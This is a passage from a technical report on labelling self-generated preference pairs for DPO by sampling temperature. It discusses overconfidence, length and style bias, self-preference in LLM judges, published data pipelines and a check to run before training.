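Some models' answers to certain prompts already vary little before this training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the leading option's raw score was over 14 points above its rival's, which makes it more than a million times as likely at T = 1 and still about 1,100 times as likely at T = 2. Most pairs of low- and high-temperature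 samples from such a prompt would contain the same choice twice.

A developer may be able to recover some of the lost variety after training. In the ideal case, sampling the trained model at a temperature equal to the exponent restores the original probabilities, but even with β = 0.5 this requires T = 5.4, which many services do not allow. Another option is to change the prompt, as in *Verbalized Sampling*, which asks the model for five answers together with their probabilities. This raised automatic variety scores, where 100% is the most varied, from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes. People also rated the jokes as more varied, at 3.01 out of 4 compared with 1.83. These tests used ordinary aligned models, so they do not show how much variety would survive training on temperature pairs.

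### Overconfidence

Sharpening makes a model more confident in its top answers without making them correct more often. Suppose a model is well calibrated, so top answers with a probability of 60% are correct 60% of the time. After ideal DPO with temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9 and β = 0.5, the model gives those same answers a probability of 90%, but they are still correct 60% of the time. Anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to check will check too few.

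Sumit and colleagues found a milder effect of this kind in repeated self-training. They distinguish a model's overall confidence from its AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model started out calibrated, but after five rounds its average confidence was about 5 points above its accuracy. Its AUROC hardly changed (0.711 to 0.704).

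Top-p truncation contributed to a feedback loop in which each more confident model produced less varied training answers for the next. The truncation left only one possible token at 73% of positions at the start and at 90% after five rounds.

In another test, Sumit and colleagues trained only on the half of each round's answers that the model was most confident in. This experiment is their closest to labelling by temperature, and it made the overconfidence worse, although they ran it only once.

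Adjusting the temperature after each round reversed most of the shift. The new temperature was chosen so that the model's average uncertainty on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. For all but one training method, the remaining calibration error was within 0.01 of what was achievable using correct answers. This adjustment should suit temperature pairs, because training on them ideally changes only the temperature. It still requires some correct answers to calibrate the starting model, and it cannot repair damage to the ranking of answers by confidence, such as the drop in accuracy among the model's most confident answers.

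*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also found that models grew more overconfident over repeated rounds of three self-improvement methods, and that calibrating them afterwards largely removed the overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning tends to produce calibrated models, while DPO and two reinforcement learning methods make them overconfident. They propose that this happens because models exploit the reward, but training on temperature pairs can cause overconfidence without such exploitation.

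### Length and style

DPO easily picks up differences in length between the chosen and rejected samples. Park and Ermon (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO models exploit length heavily. Controlling for length improved win rates by up to 20%, even though the GPT-4 judge was known to favour long answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO objective is itself sensitive to length, apart from any preference in the data. Its correction shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

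Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of the lengths of low- and high-temperature answers, and which are longer may differ between models. Suppose a model decides after each sentence whether to stop. If it stops 40% of the time at T = 1, its answers average 4.9 sentences at T = 0.3 and 2.6 at T = 0.9, so the chosen, low-temperature answers would be longer. If it stops 60% of the time, the averages are 1.3 and 1.6, and the chosen answers would be shorter. Broken text can also affect length, since La Rosa's high-temperature answers often ran to the length limit.

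The developer can measure the length difference between paired samples before training by comparing token counts, and can then drop pairs with very different lengths, as the LLM-jp developers did. Neither step needs a judge. Small differences may still matter if they are consistent, as they did with the headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

There is some direct evidence about style. Proskurina and colleagues had their model continue human biographies at four temperatures. The low-temperature text had a much less varied vocabulary than the human text, but variety approached the human level at T = 0.9 and exceeded it at 1.2. The continuations at 0.3 and 0.6 also stayed closer in meaning to the opening words than human continuations did.

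Overall, the texts sampled at temperatures 0.6 and 0.9 were the most similar to human writing. A pair sampled at 0.3 and 0.9 would therefore tend to mark the less human-like biography as chosen. The measurements cover one kind of text from a model with half a billion parameters, so a larger assistant may differ. They also describe only the training material, and how much of this style a model would absorb through DPO is untested.

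### Letting the model judge its own answers

A developer who wants to keep everything on one machine could have the model choose the better of the two answers. The label would then depend on the answers' content, but the model may still favour the likely text that low-temperature sampling produces.

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4 significantly favoured its own answers. They also found that judge models gave higher ratings than people did to texts with low perplexity, meaning texts to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not the judge had written them. Low-temperature answers have low perplexity almost by definition, so a model with this bias, judging its own samples, would often pick the answer already labelled as preferred because of its low temperature.

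Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In tests of judges comparing Chinese and English answers, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, explaining roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts to which the judges assigned similar probabilities. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 for programming but only 1.03 for health questions. Self-preference was stronger when judges recognised an answer as their own, and it increased with length on both tasks.

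*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the judges' selections and each judge's severity. However, telling a judge that a text was its own or someone else's changed the score it gave to the same text.

A model's bias towards work it recognises as its own matters less in a temperature pair, because the model wrote both answers and the bias should favour them about equally. Biases related to familiarity and length are the bigger concern, because the two answers can differ in either.

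Some apparent self-preference is justified, because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that use tasks with checkable answers to separate harmful self-preference from cases where the judge's own answers, or those of related models, are better. Counting only how often a judge picks its own answers can conflate the two.

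Models' stated confidence can also separate their correct answers from their wrong ones much better than chance. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to state their confidence along with their answers to 100 trivia questions. After they corrected errors in the benchmark, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. In six of the two models' 17 errors, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer, so asking for confidence can reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling does not.

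These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, and the result does not extend to every task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested whether six frontier models could identify the answer a seventeen-year-old had written, and found that for five of them stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when they were wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports more generally that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers.

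Repeated self-judgement can make this worse. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models revised their own work over ten rounds using their own feedback. On translation, the scores they gave themselves moved further from an independent measure based on reference translations, mainly because the translations were not improving. The same bias grew in mathematical reasoning and in writing under set constraints. GPT-4 and Gemini resisted it somewhat better in translation but still showed it. The experiment revised answers without updating the models' weights, so it does not show what happens when self-judged pairs are used for DPO.

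Narrower questions may produce better labels. Lee and Liang gained more from three specific checks than from asking a model only whether its solution was correct. A developer worried about flattery could ask the model whether each answer praises the user, and mark the one that does as rejected. For the question about renting or buying, asking the model which answer is better may just repeat the leaning that produced the 60%.

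## How published data pipelines use temperature, and what supplies the label

In published pipelines that build preference pairs from a model's own answers, temperature only affects how varied the answers are. The label comes from a judge or a reward model.

### Two temperatures and a judge

NVIDIA's two-temperature pipeline names its 0.9 setting "creative" and its 0.3 setting "precise" in the configuration file, but these names don't affect the label. The same model supplies the label, again at T = 0.9, by returning the letter of the answer it judges more helpful and correct.

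The judge model always receives the high-temperature answer as A and the low-temperature one as B. Judge models can favour an answer because of its position, and here any such bias would follow temperature. Suppose the judge picks A in 60% of the pairs it can't otherwise separate. DPO would then learn a weak version of the reversed temperature label, which prefers the high-temperature answer. Fitting a 60:40 preference between two answers at β = 0.1 requires raising the odds of the high-temperature answer against the low-temperature one about 58-fold, although neither is better. Shuffling the order before judging would turn this bias into random noise.

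Sampling the verdict at T = 0.9 adds its own noise. If the judge would pick one answer 80% of the time at T = 1, it will still pick the other about 18% of the time at T = 0.9. Greedy decoding would avoid this noise.

The guide suggests a wider gap between the two temperatures if the judge returns many ties or unexpected results. But the published format requires the judge to answer A or B, so a tie would be recorded as an arbitrary choice. A developer could instead add a "tie" option and drop the tied pairs. A wider gap makes the pairs easier to judge but can also make them less useful. NVIDIA's file leaves truncation off, and some of La Rosa's models broke down when sampled above T = 1 without truncation.

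With a small change to this pipeline, a developer could test the temperature label by shuffling the order of the answers, recording which temperature produced each one, and counting how often the judge picks the low-temperature answer. NVIDIA's guide doesn't report this count. Removing the judge would save little computing, because its verdict is one letter and each answer can run to 1,024 tokens.

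### One temperature and a score

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models sampled every answer at the same temperature and used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a judge. It scored most answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and answers to safety prompts from 1 to 5 for safety. For helpfulness, the developers kept the best and worst answers as a pair only if the best scored above 6 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower. Prompts whose four answers were all similar or all bad therefore added nothing to the training data, whereas labelling answers by temperature would keep a pair from every such prompt.

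These filters left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the number of pairs varied widely between kinds of prompt. One set of mathematics problems produced 5,000 pairs when the model reasoned briefly but only 874 when it reasoned at length. Longer reasoning may have made the four answers closer in quality, although the limits on length may also have removed some pairs.

The developers dropped pairs whose answers had very different lengths and told the judge not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning. Their DPO loss used the total log-probability of each answer instead of an average per token, which gives length more influence and makes filtering by length more important.

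Liu and colleagues ruled out Claude, Llama and OpenAI's proprietary models as judges because the terms of use might restrict what they could do with the resulting data and models. The judge they chose, gpt-oss-120b, had also written most of the answers that their models learned to imitate before DPO. If it has the self-preference that researchers have found in other judges, it may have given the highest scores to the answers most like its own. Liu and colleagues compare the finished models with other models, not with the same models before DPO, so their results don't show how much the preference labels helped.

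### Choosing the rejected answer

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more answers often doesn't give better pairs, even though the best answer improves and its contrast with the worst one grows. They sampled up to 200 answers per prompt at T = 0.8 from four Llama and Mistral models, scored them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Performance did not improve steadily as the number of samples grew, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct it clearly declined.

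The table gives that model's win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, with up to 400 samples. The first row comes from earlier work by Meng and colleagues.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | Worst of 5 | 48.2% |
| Best of 400 | Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Best of 400 | Worst of 5 | 49.1% |

The last two rows use equally good chosen answers, so the extremely bad rejected answers caused the drop. Even with a better rejected answer, sampling 80 times as much gained only 0.9 points over the first row.

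To find out how bad the rejected answer should be, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. They trained models on all 21 pairings of seven positions, from the lowest score to the highest. The best pairing was usually a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best sample with the worst. Pairs whose scores were too close did much worse. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%.

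They recommend the worst of five samples as a practical substitute for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. But if the scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. Rejected answers therefore seem to be useful across a fairly wide range of scores, excluding the extremes.

Training on the best and worst answers produced the lowest loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Temperature pairs could have the same problem if the rejected answer is sampled at a very high temperature.

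None of the 21 pairings made a model worse than it was before DPO. But the reward model had ranked the chosen answer higher in every pair, so these results don't show how well DPO tolerates wrong labels.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, tested the temperature of the rejected answer more directly. They borrowed the idea of a "hard negative" from search engines, which learn more from a wrong result that looks right than from an irrelevant one. They trained Mathstral-7B, a model for mathematics, with repeated DPO on grade-school problems. The chosen answer was always correct, and the rejected one came from one of four sources:

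- an answer to an unrelated prompt
- an answer to a different mathematics problem
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at T = 1
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at T = 0.7

Each source of rejected answers produced a better model than the one before it, so the wrong answers sampled at the lowest temperature were the most useful to reject. This makes sense because they are the mistakes the model is most likely to make. Labelling answers by temperature would mark many of them as chosen instead of rejected.

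In a second test, Jin and colleagues varied the sampling temperature for two general models and used a reward model to choose between the answers. Results improved as they lowered the temperature to about 1.0 for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Gemma-2-2B. Below that, the answers to a prompt became too similar and the trained models got worse. The limit depends on the set-up. When they drew ten answers per prompt and used different losses, they searched temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2 and chose 0.8 for the same Mistral model. Temperature is therefore useful for controlling how difficult the comparison is, provided that something other than temperature determines which answer is better.

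### Substitutes for a distrusted judge

A developer who distrusts a single judge model can label pairs in several ways other than by temperature. These methods differ mainly in how much information they add from outside the model being trained.

| Source of the label | Information from outside the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running code or checking answers | Whether the answer works or matches a key | Writing tests or an answer key |
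| A small human-labelled sample | People's views on some of the developer's own prompts | Hours of reading |
| Several judges, each shown both orders | Whatever the judge models know | Four verdicts per pair with two judges |
| The model's own yes-or-no verdict | None | Two short verdicts per pair |
| Contrasting prompts | None | Nothing beyond the two answers |

Jin and colleagues also used DPO on a Mistral 7B model that had already been fine-tuned on mathematics. They sampled 20 answers per problem, labelled each as correct or incorrect by checking its final result, and paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. Greedy accuracy rose from 76.8% to 79.9% on grade-school problems and from 23.3% to 25.0% on competition problems. The share of competition problems solved at least once in 100 attempts, which sharpening can reduce, also rose slightly, from 67.8% to 68.5%.

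Such a check can still accept a correct result reached by faulty reasoning, or a program that fails on an untested case. It also covers only part of what matters in most answers. For the tablet leaflets, a program could check whether an answer mentions food when the leaflet does, but not whether a worried patient would understand it. Even a partial check may be worth having, since Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped more when a larger share of the accepted answers were correct.

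A few hundred human-labelled comparisons are probably too few to train on, but they can show which cheaper source of labels to trust. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a source that is right 80% of the time from chance, but not one that is right 55% of the time. One person would need about 17 hours to label 200 pairs at five minutes each. A hospital could ask its own pharmacist to label them, so that no messages leave the hospital.

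Choi and colleagues needed only 100 pairs to show that their automatic faithfulness score tracks differences readers notice. The main weaknesses of human judgement are that people miss errors, especially in long answers, and that one person's preferences may not match those of the users.

A developer can find verdicts that depend on position by showing a judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. If the judge sees each pair once, in random order, it is right 70% of the time. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which both verdicts agree, and the errors are independent, 56% of the pairs remain and 86% of their labels are right.

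In practice, judges' errors are rarely independent. A judge biased towards long answers will favour them in either order, so swapping the order doesn't remove the bias. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Ye and colleagues had some success requiring two factuality metrics to agree, but two chat models trained on similar preference data may share more of their biases than those metrics did.

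**The model's own yes-or-no verdict.** Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, had a model judge one answer at a time. (Their "implicit preference optimization" is unrelated to the identity preference optimisation described earlier.) They ask whether the answer is suitable, and instead of sampling a verdict they read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word:

score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

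In one example, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67 and a faulty one scored 0.35. The method needs no sampling, so it avoids the random verdicts in NVIDIA's pipeline. It also doesn't place one answer before the other.

The scoring method was tested on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the better answer higher in 77.7% of pairs on average, and Mistral-7B-Instruct in 78.1%. When the same models instead gave each answer a mark out of five, the figures were only 49.8% and 17.4%, largely because the models often gave both answers the same mark.

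Accuracy depends heavily on the question and the subject. Qwen's accuracy was 93.2% on safety and 56.2% on mathematics. When Garg and colleagues used questions written for the wrong subject, these figures fell to 57.9% and 21.5%. Larger models were not always better. On mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B scored 88.1% and Llama-3-8B only 55.0%. A developer would therefore need some trusted labels to know whether the verdicts are worth using. RewardBench includes answers from different sources, and two answers from one model are probably harder to tell apart.

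Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used contrasting prompts in *Just Say What You Want*. They asked a model for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth a lower score, such as 3, then marked the first as chosen and the second as rejected without comparing them. This takes the same compute as temperature pairs, but the label has some connection to quality because the model was asked for a better and a worse answer.

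The formula for two independent sources of answers shows why this matters. If q_10 and q_3 are the frozen model's probabilities for an answer under the two requests, ideal DPO gives

p(y) ∝ q(y) · [ q_10(y) / q_3(y) ]^(1/β)

An answer that is equally likely under both requests gains nothing, however likely it is. If the model recommends renting in 60% of its answers to either request, with the same wording under both, that share stays at 60%. Temperature pairs at 0.3 and 0.9, with β = 0.5, would raise it to 90%. The ratio instead favours whatever the model associates with a high score, which may or may not be quality.

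Xu and colleagues trained two Mistral models for three rounds with a DPO variant that averages over length. The table shows the models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In the comparison method, each model scored its own answers out of five.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preference training only | 21.5% | 30.4% |
| Own marks, best round | 20.8% | 27.9% |
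| Contrasting prompts, round 1 | 23.4% | 32.5% |
| Contrasting prompts, round 3 | 25.9% | 34.5% |

The comparison is less impressive than it looks. Mistral-7B gave about 80% of its answers the same mark, so marking was a weak form of self-judgement, and Garg and colleagues' method might have done better. Scores on MT-Bench hardly changed. Some of the benefit came without further training, since asking the starting model for a 10-out-of-10 answer raised its win rate from 21.5% to 22.5%.

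Harder comparisons also helped in Xu and colleagues' work. They raised the score requested for the rejected answer in each round, which brought the two answers closer together. When they kept the requested score at 3, Mistral-7B reached only 23.7% in the third round.

Scores from a separate reward model confirmed that requests for higher scores produced better answers on average. But the model being trained also learns from any other difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Xu and colleagues had to filter out some answers that opened by announcing a "10-score answer". For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the raw win rate rose by 7.8 points and the length-controlled win rate by 4.1, so part of the improvement probably came from longer answers. Their proof that the chosen answers are better assumes that the scores a model associates with its answers centre on their true quality, which is itself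 in doubt. The models had also been trained earlier on preference data that used outside judgements, and Xu and colleagues report that the method works better after such training.

### A check before training

Whatever the label, a developer can test it on a sample of pairs before running DPO. For temperature pairs, the test has five steps:

1. Draw pairs at random from each kind of prompt.
2. Hide the temperatures and shuffle the order of the two answers.
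3. Have a person, an answer key or an independent judge mark the better answer or declare a tie.
4. Set the ties aside and count how often the low-temperature answer is the better one.
5. Do the same for a rule that looks only at length, always preferring the longer answer or always the shorter, whichever is right more often.

The temperature label should be compared with a length rule, which prefers the longer answer, because the label can beat chance merely by tracking length. Suppose a sample of 300 pairs contains 100 ties, and the temperature label is right on 120 of the other 200. That is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the label does better than chance. But the length rule is right on 118 of those 200 pairs, almost as many.

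The temperature label and the length rule can differ in accuracy only on pairs where they favour different answers. Suppose there are 50 such pairs, and the temperature label is right on 26 and the length rule on 24. This result is no reason to think that temperature adds any information beyond length, and DPO would probably teach the model to write longer answers. If the temperature label were right on 38 of the 50, it would clearly be capturing something other than length.

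The developer should repeat the count without pairs in which one answer is garbled or cut off. Separate counts for each kind of prompt can show whether good results on arithmetic hide bad ones on advice. Ties also matter, because DPO would train on them and they make up a third of the pairs in this example. Labels that are only slightly better than chance need a much larger sample, as the calculation from Apple's figures showed.

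The model being trained is a poor choice for step 3 because it may favour the low-temperature answer just for being more familiar. An independent judge model or a program avoids this problem, but one reliable enough to check the sample can usually label the whole dataset too. The temperature label therefore saves work mainly when people do the checking, since they can read 300 pairs but not 30,000.
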